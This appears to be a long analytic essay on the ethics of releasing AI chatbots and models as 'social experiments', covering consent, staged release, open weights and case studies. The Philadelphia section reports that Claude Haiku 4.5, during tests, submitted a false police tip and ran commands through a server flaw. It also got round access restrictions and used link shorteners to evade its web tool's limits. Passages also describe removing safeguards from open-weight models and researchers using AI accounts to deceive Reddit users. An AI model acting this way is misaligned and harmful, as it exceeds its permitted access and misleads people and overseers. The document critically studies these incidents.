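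The idea is older than van de Poel's paper. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as social experimentation in a 1983 textbook, and in 2007 a European expert group worried about citizens who become subjects "in experiments which are not called by name".

### Consent to unknown risks

Martin and Schinzinger thought informed consent should decide whether such an experiment was acceptable. Van de Poel doubts this can work, because the information a rational person would want before agreeing to an experimental technology may not exist. In a drug trial, by contrast, researchers usually know the possible effects, even if they can't say how likely each one is.

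Suppose the team with the conversational model asks every visitor to its demo to sign a consent form. The team can warn that the chatbot may insult visitors or give them bad medical advice, but it can't describe a harm that nobody has thought of. It could honestly add that the chatbot may affect them in unforeseen ways, and adults are free to accept such a risk. But their consent would protect them less than usual, because they couldn't judge how large the risk was.

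The consent form also doesn't cover people who don't use the chatbot. If a visitor starts telling the chatbot things they used to tell their sister, the sister is affected too, but nobody asked for her consent. The team couldn't find all such people. Even if it could, requiring everyone's consent would let any one of them block a chatbot that helped thousands of others.

Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a group of representatives could consent on behalf of people who can't be found. Van de Poel points out that they didn't say whether the representatives must be unanimous. If they must, each has a veto. If a majority is enough, the outvoted minority hasn't consented, so the procedure is a kind of democratic decision. Van de Poel thinks such a decision can be justified but needs other protections.

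### Sixteen conditions

To find those protections, van de Poel started from four principles common in medical ethics: avoid harm (non-maleficence), do good (beneficence), respect people's autonomy, and treat them justly. Van de Poel took three sets of rules for research on people (the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the US federal rule), matched each article to one or more of these principles, and rewrote the requirements to apply to technology.

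Van de Poel adapts some conditions from medical ethics with little change. Just as a doctor must be ready to end a trial that is hurting people, the makers of a technology must be ready to stop or change it. Other conditions needed more revision. Medical codes require the benefits to outweigh the risks, but nobody can compare them when the risks are unknown, so van de Poel asks only that it be reasonable to expect some benefit to society. In place of individual consent, the people affected must receive information, have some influence over the experiment and be able to leave it, and a democratically legitimate body must approve it. The conditions on justice are partly meant to stop a majority from sacrificing a few people for everyone else's benefit.

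The table applies the conditions to two cases, the demo and a service like ChatGPT. The demo is open for two months to 300 adults, who need a password. It has a time limit, a notice about known dangers and a button for reporting problems, and the team has already tested the model's replies. The verdicts are rough, and people could reasonably dispute several of them.

| Condition | Demo with 300 visitors | Chatbot with hundreds of millions of users |
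|---|---|---|
| **Non-maleficence** | | |
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks | **Met:** the team has finished its laboratory tests | **Partly met:** companies test a lot, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025 |
| 2. Monitoring that respects privacy | **Partly met:** visitors can report bad replies, but not changes they don't notice | **Partly met:** the company can look for distress in conversations, but not in the rest of users' lives |
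| 3. Able and willing to change or stop | **Met:** the team can switch it off at any time | **Partly met:** it can replace a bad version, but closing the service would be very costly |
| 4. Reasonable containment of risks | **Met:** password, time limit and cap on numbers | **Partly met:** safeguards improve the replies, but effects reach people who never use it |
| 5. Deliberate, gradual growth | **Met:** the team decides when to admit more people | **Unmet:** ChatGPT grew faster than anyone could study a year of use |
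| 6. Flexibility and no lock-in | **Met:** nothing else depends on the demo | **Partly met:** users can switch to a rival, but schools and offices now rely on chatbots |
| 7. No damage to society's resilience | **Met:** visitors keep their other sources of help | **Partly met:** those sources still exist, but people may use them less |
| **Beneficence** | | |
| 8. Reasonable to expect social benefits | **Met:** the public can see how such models fail | **Met:** people use it for work, study and advice |
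| 9. Clear responsibilities | **Met:** a named person reads the complaints | **Partly met:** the company runs the model, but nobody is in charge of its effects on society |
| **Respect for autonomy** | | |
| 10. Subjects are informed | **Partly met:** the notice covers known harms and reaches only visitors | **Partly met:** users see warnings, but few would think they were in an experiment |
| 11. Democratic approval | **Unmet:** at most, a university committee has reviewed it | **Unmet:** some legislatures regulate chatbots, but none approved the launch |
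| 12. Subjects have influence | **Partly met:** complaints can change the demo, but visitors didn't help to plan it | **Partly met:** users' ratings change the model, but users don't set its aims |
| 13. Subjects can withdraw | **Met:** visitors can leave and have their conversations deleted | **Partly met:** users can quit unless a school or employer requires it |
| **Justice** | | |
| 14. Protection for vulnerable people | **Partly met:** there is an age limit, but the team can't tell who is lonely | **Partly met:** safeguards exist, but families have sued over the deaths of teenagers |
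| 15. Fair share of risks and benefits | **Partly met:** visitors take the risk and the team gets the paper | **Partly met:** most users gain something, but a few may suffer severe harm |
| 16. Harm is reversible or compensated | **Partly met:** most harm would be minor, but the team has no fund for the rest | **Partly met:** some families have reached settlements with a chatbot company |

Van de Poel intends the conditions as obligations that hold unless there is a stronger moral reason to set one aside, so adding up the verdicts would be a mistake. For example, the chatbot demo lacks democratic approval, but it would be unreasonable to ask a parliament to vote on a demo for 300 people.

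*Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg, van de Poel and a colleague, 2025) proposes that an ethics committee review small early trials of AI in schools. If these showed signs of harmful dependence, the committee could pass the decision about larger trials to a public body. By that standard, the demo needs only a committee's review, but a service with hundreds of millions of users should have gone before a public body long ago.

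### From 300 users to 500 million

The demo does better in the table largely because it is small, which also limits what the team can learn from it. The difference in size matters most for five of the conditions.

Dekker and colleagues recommend that when an AI system works with little human supervision, researchers actively ask users about problems as well as give them a way to report them. A research team could ask users how often they see their friends, before they start and again two months later. A company has far more data, but OpenAI's weekly counts of users in distress don't show whether ChatGPT contributed to their distress. To find out, the company could withhold a new feature from a random group of users for six months and compare them with everyone else. People might well object to this as an experiment on users, but giving the feature to everyone at once exposes more people to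 any harm it causes, and the company learns less about its effects.

The team can stop its demo with a few days' notice. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours, but it had an earlier version that people already knew and liked. If the harm came from chatbots in general, restoring an earlier model wouldn't help. Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, adds that engineers can redesign a toaster to remove a particular danger, but can't so easily alter a language model in response to one bad outcome. A school or hospital that rents access to someone else's model can't alter it at all, and can only change how it uses the model or stop using it.

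Adding users slowly limits how many people can be hurt before anyone finds out. By the same calculation as for the month-long trials, if none of the first 300 users is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be about 1%. If the team then admits 3,000 people, as many as 30 of them might be seriously harmed, compared with 6 if it admits 600. In general, if none of the first *n* users is seriously harmed, the rate could still be about 3/*n*, so admitting *k* times as many people next could seriously harm up to about 3*k* of them.

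Releasing a chatbot in stages works only if the harm appears during a stage and somebody recognises it. A team that doubles its users every month would pass a million within a year. It would then have good evidence about harms that take a few weeks to appear, but none about harms that take two years. A company that wants to learn about slow harms has to spend a long time at a size where it could still turn back, and its investors and rivals give it strong reasons not to.

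A visitor can withdraw from a chatbot demo by closing a browser tab. Withdrawing is harder for someone whose employer has moved its help desk to a chatbot, or whose friends have all started confiding in one. Emotional attachment can also make leaving painful for users who are free to go. *Prototype Ethics* (2025), Mollen's doctoral thesis on testing technology outside the laboratory, concludes that researchers can't uphold the right to withdraw in much of this work without severely altering it.

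Compensating people requires knowing who they are and what hurt them. Mollen notes that this may be impossible when researchers can't identify the people their test affected. A family with a complete record of a teenager's conversations can sue, but a person whose friends gradually stopped calling has no record to show and may not connect the loss with a chatbot. If a harm takes many years to discover, the company may no longer exist. Clinical trial sponsors can set aside money for injuries before a trial begins, and a chatbot company could do the same. A research team could ask before launch whether its university's insurance covers visitors to a website.

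### Testing outside the laboratory

Mollen's paper is narrower than van de Poel's. It covers deliberate tests of language models in the places where people will use them, such as schools, offices and websites, but does not address whether every release is an experiment.

Mollen thinks such tests are necessary because benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) have weaknesses beyond the narrow scope and artificial conditions of any laboratory test. A score for "fairness" or "safety" may not measure what people mean by those words. Some effects, such as job losses, aren't properties of a model, so testing the model alone can't reveal them. Forecasts also have weaknesses, because nobody fully understands how large models work, and the models can turn out to have abilities their makers didn't expect.

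But these tests can also hurt people, and the rules depend more on who runs them than on what they do. *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology* (Mollen, 2024) compares academics, who must follow strict rules when they experiment on people, with companies that run A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a product and the company compares the results. Some of these tests involve millions of people who may not know about them, and companies don't need an ethics committee's approval to run them. Police forces and other public bodies often work without strict rules too.

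Mollen sees no difference between academic and company research that would justify holding them to different standards. The different standards also create a loophole, because academics can work with a company that collects data in ways a university wouldn't allow. The company may then keep what it learns private, so the people who took the risk don't share in the knowledge.

One could accept all of this and conclude that the rules for academics are too strict. Scientists need approval to interview people, for example, and journalists don't. Mollen wants to make the rules consistent by protecting the people in unregulated tests. This seems right for a test that might affect a user's mental health, since the user is in the same danger whoever runs it, but it is much less obvious for a harmless survey.

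The EU's AI Act already sets conditions for certain real-world tests of "high-risk" AI systems, including informed consent, extra protection for vulnerable people and a registered plan. Mollen warns that requirements like these can turn into box-ticking. The alternative is to train researchers and encourage them to care about the people they affect, but this doesn't protect the public from researchers who don't care.

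### Does the word "experiment" add anything?

Van de Poel proposes asking whether a technology is an acceptable social experiment instead of whether it is ethically acceptable, in the hope that the new question is easier to answer (*Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, Oxford University Press, a summary of a chapter from Martin Peterson's textbook). Peterson, a philosopher, objects that this merely replaces one question with another. In *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017), he criticises three possible motivations for the idea.

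Peterson is right that calling a chatbot a social experiment doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. Someone still has to judge whether the experiment is a good one, and all sixteen conditions could be stated without the word. But asking whether releasing a chatbot is an acceptable experiment differs from asking for one verdict on the model, because the answer depends on how its makers introduce it. The same model can pass as a demo for 300 people and fail as a service launched to everyone in a weekend. The question also has to be asked again as evidence comes in. Peterson used Harry Truman's decision to drop the atom bomb as a counterexample. Van de Poel answered, in *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), that it clearly mattered whether there were other ways to stop the war. The first of the sixteen conditions similarly requires a team to ask whether it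 could learn the same thing without involving the public.

It is unclear whether people make better decisions when they think this way. According to the Oxford summary, no institution has ever formally tried it.

Another objection is that the word "experiment" no longer means much if it covers every new product. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes experiments from mere observation, and *Editors' Overview*, the introduction to a collection of papers on the subject, describes his further distinction between two kinds of experiment. An epistemic experiment is meant to reveal how something works, while an action-guiding one is meant to show whether an action brings about a result people want, such as whether a drug cures patients. An ordinary chatbot launch is neither, because nobody has arranged it so that the outcome will answer a question.

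Kroes (2015) gives a related reason in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*. In science, experimenters stand outside the system they study. They set the conditions, leave the system alone while they watch it, and decide when to stop. A technology that depends on laws, institutions and the behaviour of its operators has no experimenter outside it. A chatbot company, for instance, is part of the system it would be studying. It changes the model while people are using it, and competitors, regulators and users all respond.

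This is correct as a point about science, and it is a useful warning. A company that calls its launch an experiment may sound as if it is carefully gathering evidence when it is only selling a product. Van de Poel accepts that a social experiment may have no identifiable experimenter and that people learn from it by trial and error. *Editors' Overview* also mentions Viola Schiaffonati's idea that people can exercise control after a technology has entered society, without having anticipated everything. OpenAI exercised this kind of control when it withdrew the April update.

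The moral argument still holds even if Hansson and Kroes are right about the word "experiment". Researchers have duties to the people in a drug trial mainly because the trial exposes those people to a danger that nobody fully understands. A control group helps researchers learn from the trial, but a patient who gets an untested drug without one is in just as much danger. If a chatbot launch is too disorderly to count as an experiment, that is hardly a reason to expect less of the company. So "social experiment" is best understood as an analogy that reminds people of duties they would have anyway.

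### The University of Zurich study on Reddit

Some research on language models is an experiment in the ordinary sense, and its subjects may still not know about it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested how well AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view.

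The researchers used accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people to post more than 1,700 comments written by language models. Some comments responded only to the post. Others were tailored to the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model guessed from their posting history. A third set imitated comments that had already earned deltas. The researchers measured success by the number of deltas their comments received.

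Many of the comments included an invented life story. Different accounts were presented as belonging to a male rape survivor, a counsellor for victims of abuse, and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent.

A university ethics committee had reviewed the project in 2024 and, according to the university, considered it exceptionally challenging. The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments, but the researchers didn't because they thought people would behave differently if they knew. They said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful, and that the subject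 was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

The researchers reported in a draft paper that the AI comments were three to six times as likely as human ones to earn a delta. But the people and the AI weren't doing the same task. Many human commenters write a quick reply for fun, and few would pretend to be a trauma counsellor. A delta also records only what someone said in public that day, so the study doesn't show that the change of mind lasted.

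The researchers told the moderators about the study after it was over, and the moderators told the members in April 2025. The moderators also complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first said that the risks had been minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university said its committee would review such studies more strictly.

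The forum's members bore the risk, while the researchers stood to gain a paper. A rape survivor may have confided in an account that only pretended to be another survivor, and everyone on the forum now has more reason to wonder whether they are arguing with a person. The study broke the conditions that subjects be informed, have influence over the experiment and be able to withdraw, since people can't leave an experiment they don't know about. It also failed to protect vulnerable people, and its approval was far from democratic.

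The researchers' best defence is that propagandists could do the same thing in secret, so society needs to know how well it works. This is a real benefit, and ethics committees sometimes allow deception when a study would otherwise be impossible, the risk is small and the subjects learn the truth afterwards. But van de Poel's first condition is that there is no other way to get the knowledge, and there was at least a partial one. As the moderators pointed out, OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of posts from the same forum, without deceiving anyone on it. Paid volunteers could also have argued with undisclosed chatbots after agreeing to take part in a study that might mislead them. The results would have been less realistic, but neither design needed the invented rape survivor.

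### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A language model can also endanger people who don't use it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in its public tip form with false information. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to remember somebody matching the description in the area, but left the name and contact fields blank.

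Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the tip. Two days later the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of unintended action on real websites:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
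- submitting a sensitive form
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of the model's own web tool

Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. It called the impact minimal and less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September.

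This seems a fair description of what happened with the false tip, because the police had marked it as spam. But the police also pointed out that such cases involve real victims and grieving families. A more convincing tip could have taken up several days of detectives' time or given a family false hope. The company would have learned from a test that put people at risk who had never heard of it.

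The clearest failure was in containing the risk, because a model that chooses its own tasks on random live pages will sooner or later find a form with real consequences. Monitoring also failed, since the police would otherwise have known in July. The websites' operators hadn't been informed and had no way to opt out. Anthropic did better at stopping and changing its tests, though only after the fact. It also published the cases, so other companies can learn from them.

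Unlike the Zurich researchers, Anthropic didn't set out to deceive anyone. This matters for blame, but a detective who follows up a false tip wastes the same amount of time whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Tests like these are supposed to find a model's faults before the public encounters them, but this one exposed the public to a fault. The company could have learned most of what it wanted to know about filling in forms from saved copies of the pages with the submit button disabled.

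## What should be published, to whom and in what stages?

A team has several choices between keeping a model in the laboratory and letting anyone download it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges them by how much access outsiders get. The table adapts that order and adds what the team permanently gives up at each step.

| Form of release | What outsiders can do | What the team can't take back |
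|---|---|---|
| **Withheld model** | Read whatever the team writes about it | The ideas in the paper |
| **Hosted demo** | Type messages and read the replies | Conversations that have already happened |
| **Cloud access** | Connect their own programs to the model, often for a fee | Habits and products that have grown up around it |
| **Vetted download** | Study and alter the weights, if the team approves them | Any copy that leaks |
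| **Open weights** | Study, alter and pass on the weights, whoever they are | Every copy |
| **Fully open system** | Also inspect the training data and code, and build a new version | The data and the recipe as well |

Solaiman also lists staged release, which means releasing a system in steps of increasing size or access and observing what happens between steps. The table has no row for staged release because it is a way of moving down the table.

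Cloud access suits a team that wants to let outsiders run large experiments while monitoring what they do. The team can record requests, limit how many each user sends, and cut off anyone who uses the model for fraud.

Vetting the people who download a model doesn't reliably stop its weights from spreading. When Meta released its Llama model in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get the weights. VentureBeat (2023) reports that somebody posted a download link on the web forum 4chan a week later. The makers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, opened a hosted version first and planned to release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Solaiman still sees some use in vetting because it adds an obstacle. But a team can't watch what approved researchers do with the file, and one careless researcher is enough to leak it.

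### The case for openness

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes the benefits of publishing the weights of foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many purposes. One benefit is replication. Companies regularly retire their hosted models, and then nobody can repeat a study that used one. Researchers who have the weights can run the same model in ten years' time.

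Published weights also let researchers do experiments that a hosted service would block. Some researchers simulate how people behave online, including their toxic remarks, which a model with safety filters would refuse to write. Kirk and colleagues needed access to an open model's internal activity to make their chatbots warmer or colder, so some of the best evidence about emotional attachment to chatbots depends on published weights.

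Open weights also let outsiders look for what the developers missed. Someone who speaks a minority dialect can test how the model responds to it without asking the company's permission.

Closed models also concentrate power in the companies that run them, since few others can afford to build a rival. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million. With open weights, a newspaper in a language with few speakers can adapt a model for its readers, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records outside the hospital. Having a variety of models also gives some protection against a shared fault. Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks on widely used processors, put a huge number of computers at risk at once because they depended on the same few designs.

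To find the source of a model's prejudice, researchers need its training data as well as its weights, but most open releases leave the data out. Developers of open models also rarely see how people use them, so they learn less from users than a company with a hosted service does.

### The case for restraint

The main reason for restraint is that nobody can recall published weights, even if the model turns out to cause unforeseen harm. People can also remove the model's safeguards. OpenAI tried removing them from one of its own open models before releasing it. After some extra training, the model refused almost nothing and lost little of its ability (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

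The people who bear the risk of releasing a model are often not the ones who benefit. Researchers who download it have chosen to use it, but a pensioner who loses her savings to a swindler using the same model made no such choice, and replicable science does little to make up for her loss.

Supporters of openness reply that publication also helps the people who build defences. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine what determines how much it helps each side. How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It helps most those who are skilled enough to apply the work but couldn't have produced it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether they already knew about the danger, how many people will now work on it, whether a good defence exists, and how hard that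 defence is to spread.

A programmer can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send the repair to every user over the internet. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, one building at a time.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits, which, like flaws in physical locks, are hard to fix. For example, criminals once telephoned a company using an artificial copy of its chief executive's voice. People recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases.

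They deliberately leave out every benefit of publication except security, so their analysis isn't enough to decide whether to publish. It also concerns deliberate misuse, though they suggest the same questions could apply to accidents. The point about repairs carries over to slow harms. If a companion model makes people less patient with their friends, publishing its weights may help a psychologist understand why, but it won't give anyone a quick way to restore their patience.

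Even the comparison with software has become less reassuring. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

But a team can publish only part of its work. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a paper's ideas mostly help experts, its code helps less skilled people, and the weights help those who can't afford to train a model. A team could withhold the weights but publish its paper and its safety tests, which other developers can use to find faults in their own models.

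### Measuring what a release adds

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing systems and information already make possible. If a model can only repeat what is in Wikipedia, a dangerous fact in one of its replies adds very little. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing it. Suppose the team with the conversational model is worried about romance fraud, in which swindlers pretend to be in love with their victims. The steps would go roughly like this:

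1. **Identify the threat.** A gang that now pays people to write affectionate messages would have the model write them.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Such gangs already operate, and they can already download other models.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Banks delay suspicious payments, and dating sites remove fake accounts.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** The team compares its model with the ones the gangs can get today, to see whether it deceives people better or more cheaply.
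5. **Ask how easily defences could adapt.** Dating sites might cope with twice as many fake accounts but not with a hundred times as many.
6. **State the assumptions.** The team may have assumed that no gang will retrain the model on its own past conversations.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In two preliminary assessments of their own in 2024, they found little added risk from models that search for flaws in software, but considerable added risk from sexual images of real people made without consent. Open image models had made such pictures easy for amateurs to produce, and there were already victims. The finding on software may no longer hold after GLM 5.3, although turning a published fix into an attack is a different task from finding an unknown flaw.

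Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no rule for weighing benefits against risks and covers only risks that people already know about. A team that finds a low marginal risk of fraud has therefore learned nothing about harms that nobody has foreseen.

The baseline also rises as more capable models are released. Suppose ten laboratories release models one after another, each slightly more useful to swindlers than the best one already available. Each laboratory can truthfully say that its own model adds almost no risk, yet the tenth model is much more dangerous than anything that existed before the first. A laboratory can guard against this by also comparing its model with what was available two years earlier.

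A comparison made on release day can also go out of date because other people retrain the model afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends explicit triggers for re-evaluating the model. For the conversational model, one trigger might be that a version retrained as a romantic partner becomes popular.

### GPT-2, Meena and Galactica

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing English, but released only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains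 that the intervals gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

Four outside institutions helped OpenAI study the model. Cornell University studied whether people believed its text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect the model's text after someone had retrained it. OpenAI itself watched for misuse of the versions it had already released.

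People in Cornell's survey gave text from the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Middlebury researchers showed that they could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, although in August the company had estimated that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

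These were sensible questions for a nine-month trial, because a survey takes weeks. But the lack of observed misuse is weaker evidence than it seems, because hardly anyone outside OpenAI had the full model until the trial ended.

Critics thought the delay also had drawbacks. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), a doctor at Imperial College London adapted GPT-2 to write scientific abstracts in 24 hours, and could have done it much earlier if OpenAI had released everything at once. Independent researchers also found the model harder to evaluate when they had only part of it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) adds that developers who choose who gets early access can favour their friends, and that auditors may soften their criticism to keep their access. It suggests giving the choice to a neutral "staged release board".

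OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the field needed historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and had to create them if none existed. This may be the best justification for the staged release of GPT-2, which turned out to be a fairly harmless model to practise on.

Google was more restrictive with its chatbot Meena in January 2020. Adiwardana and Luong (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, reported that Meena scored 79%, against 86% for people, on a measure of whether replies made sense and were specific. The measure didn't cover harm. Google had decided against a public demo but was considering making the trained model available to help other researchers. These priorities seem reversed, because Google could have shut down a demo quickly but couldn't have recalled the model once it was released.

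In November 2022, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model for science whose training data included 48 million papers. The demo produced confident nonsense, some of it offensive. Meta closed the demo, the part it controlled, after three days, but left the models and code in circulation. The team said that researchers could still have the models, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022). Snoswell and Burgess noted in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (2022) that anyone could still use the code.

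Both companies were more wary of releasing a demo than of sharing the model itself, probably because a bad demo embarrasses its makers immediately, while harm done with someone else's copy may never be traced to them. But a demo is easier to withdraw than a shared model, so a team that decides based on fear of embarrassment will tend to be most careful with the releases it could most easily reverse.

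Willison (2023) quotes Ross Taylor, who worked on Galactica, about the model's launch. The team of eight, about the size of a university group, was overstretched. They put a base model online without checks, partly because they wanted to learn what scientists would ask it. Journalists asked it about other things instead. The demo carried four disclaimers about invented facts, and Taylor admits that these didn't work.

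ChatGPT came out two weeks later, also invented facts, and had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Joelle Pineau, a research executive at Meta, told VentureBeat that Galactica had invented less than other models, and that people had expected a finished product. If she is right, the outcry reflected the public's expectations more than the model's faults. A team that watches the first week's reactions should bear in mind that an outcry can be poor evidence about a model's faults, and that a calm week is no better.

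### The most optimistic laboratory decides

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had released a full-size model. Then two master's students at Brown University published their own version. They wanted to show that withholding the model was futile because a malicious person could easily replicate it too. They may have been right, but their release alone was enough to make a full-size model public, even though all the other groups had waited.

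*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why laboratories that decide separately release too much. Suppose several laboratories have the same model and all want what is best for the world. Each estimates the value of publishing it, with some random error, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is negative, none of them should publish, but the laboratory with the highest estimate may still do so.

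Say that the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single laboratory then publishes by mistake about 16% of the time. With *N* laboratories, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.16)^*N*,

which is about 50% for four laboratories and 82% for ten. Nobody in this example is selfish, or even optimistic on average. Bostrom and colleagues give the case of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for a touch of home and some hunting. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits. It took only one who thought it a good idea.

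They suggest three remedies. The laboratories can share their evidence and reasons, which may remove the disagreement. If the laboratories can't talk, each can allow for the curse by asking what it would think of its own estimate if all the others had decided not to publish. In one version of the model, a laboratory that is one of four should publish only if its estimate is above 1, rather than 0. Or each can keep its own opinion but act as the group decides, for example by majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the following year.

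Shevlane and Dafoe recommend a related test, in which researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They don't think researchers should treat the fact that another group will soon publish the same thing as a reason to publish. This is a good way to handle the defence that someone else would have done it anyway. The baseline for marginal risk should include a rival's model that people can already download, but not one that the rival might release next spring.

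One objection is that progress often comes from people who ignore their colleagues. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may be more likely to remember the mavericks who turned out to be right. They also consider giving a vote to people affected by the decision, which might have favoured Ellsberg. They think that modern science, with its prizes for being first, doesn't discourage people from acting alone as the Church once did.

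The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when anyone can veto a decision, because the most pessimistic person then determines the outcome. A university that lets any one of six committees stop a release will probably stop too many releases.

The calculation also assumes that the laboratories' errors are independent. Researchers who read the same papers and attend the same conferences tend to make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes weaken the curse, but they also make a vote among the researchers less trustworthy. If none of them has thought about loneliness, for example, a unanimous vote to publish is weak evidence that the system won't cause it.

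### When does a trial stage pay?

Suppose the team can publish the model's weights now or run a trial first. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the model has a 0.8 probability of being harmless and a 0.2 probability of being harmful. Publishing is worth 10 points if the model is harmless and −30 if it is harmful. The expected value of publishing now is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points.

If the team runs a trial and then publishes, it loses 3 points to the trial's work and delay. If the trial reveals the harm, the team stops early, never publishes, and loses 2 points in total. The probability that the trial reveals an existing harm is *d*.

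| What happens | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless model, published after the trial** | 0.8 | 7 |
| **Harmful model, harm detected** | 0.2 × *d* | −2 |
| **Harmful model, harm missed** | 0.2 × (1 − *d*) | −33 |

The expected value of running the trial is therefore

5.6 − 0.4*d* − 6.6(1 − *d*) = −1 + 6.2*d*.

This is more than 2 only if *d* is above about 0.48, so the trial is worth running only if it has nearly an even chance of catching the harm. A perfect trial would be worth 5.2 points. A trial that can't detect anything is worth −1, which is worse than publishing immediately or withholding the model (zero).

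Suppose the model seriously harms one user in a thousand within the trial period, and the team recognises every case. With 300 users, the chance of seeing at least one case is about 26%, below the 48% needed, so the trial isn't worth running. With 660 users, the chance just reaches 48%. For a harm that takes years to appear, *d* is close to zero at any number of users.

Most teams face a mixture of fast and slow harms. If a harm is equally likely to be a fast one that the trial would detect 90% of the time or a slow one that it would detect 5% of the time, *d* is 0.475, which is slightly too low to justify the trial. False alarms raise the required value of *d*. If the trial also has a 10% chance of flagging a harmless model as harmful, *d* has to be above 0.6.

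A worse harm doesn't always strengthen the case for a trial either. If the bad outcome were −60 instead of −30, the trial would beat immediate publication quite easily, but withholding the model would then be the best alternative. To beat withholding, the trial would need a *d* of about 0.57 (ignoring false alarms).

Staged release helps little against harms that take years to appear. It is useful for finding out whether swindlers find the model useful or whether it gives dangerous advice. For slower harms, the team gets more protection by keeping to a form of release it can stop than by using one as a temporary step before releasing the weights.

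### Release practice in 2025 and 2026

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous other people could make them. Its staff retrained the larger model to maximize its ability in biology and cybersecurity, assuming an attacker with skilled engineers and a large budget. Wallace and colleagues report that the retrained model generally performed worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI had already rated below its "High" level of danger. On most of the biology tests, some existing open model did about as well as gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model didn't reach the High level.

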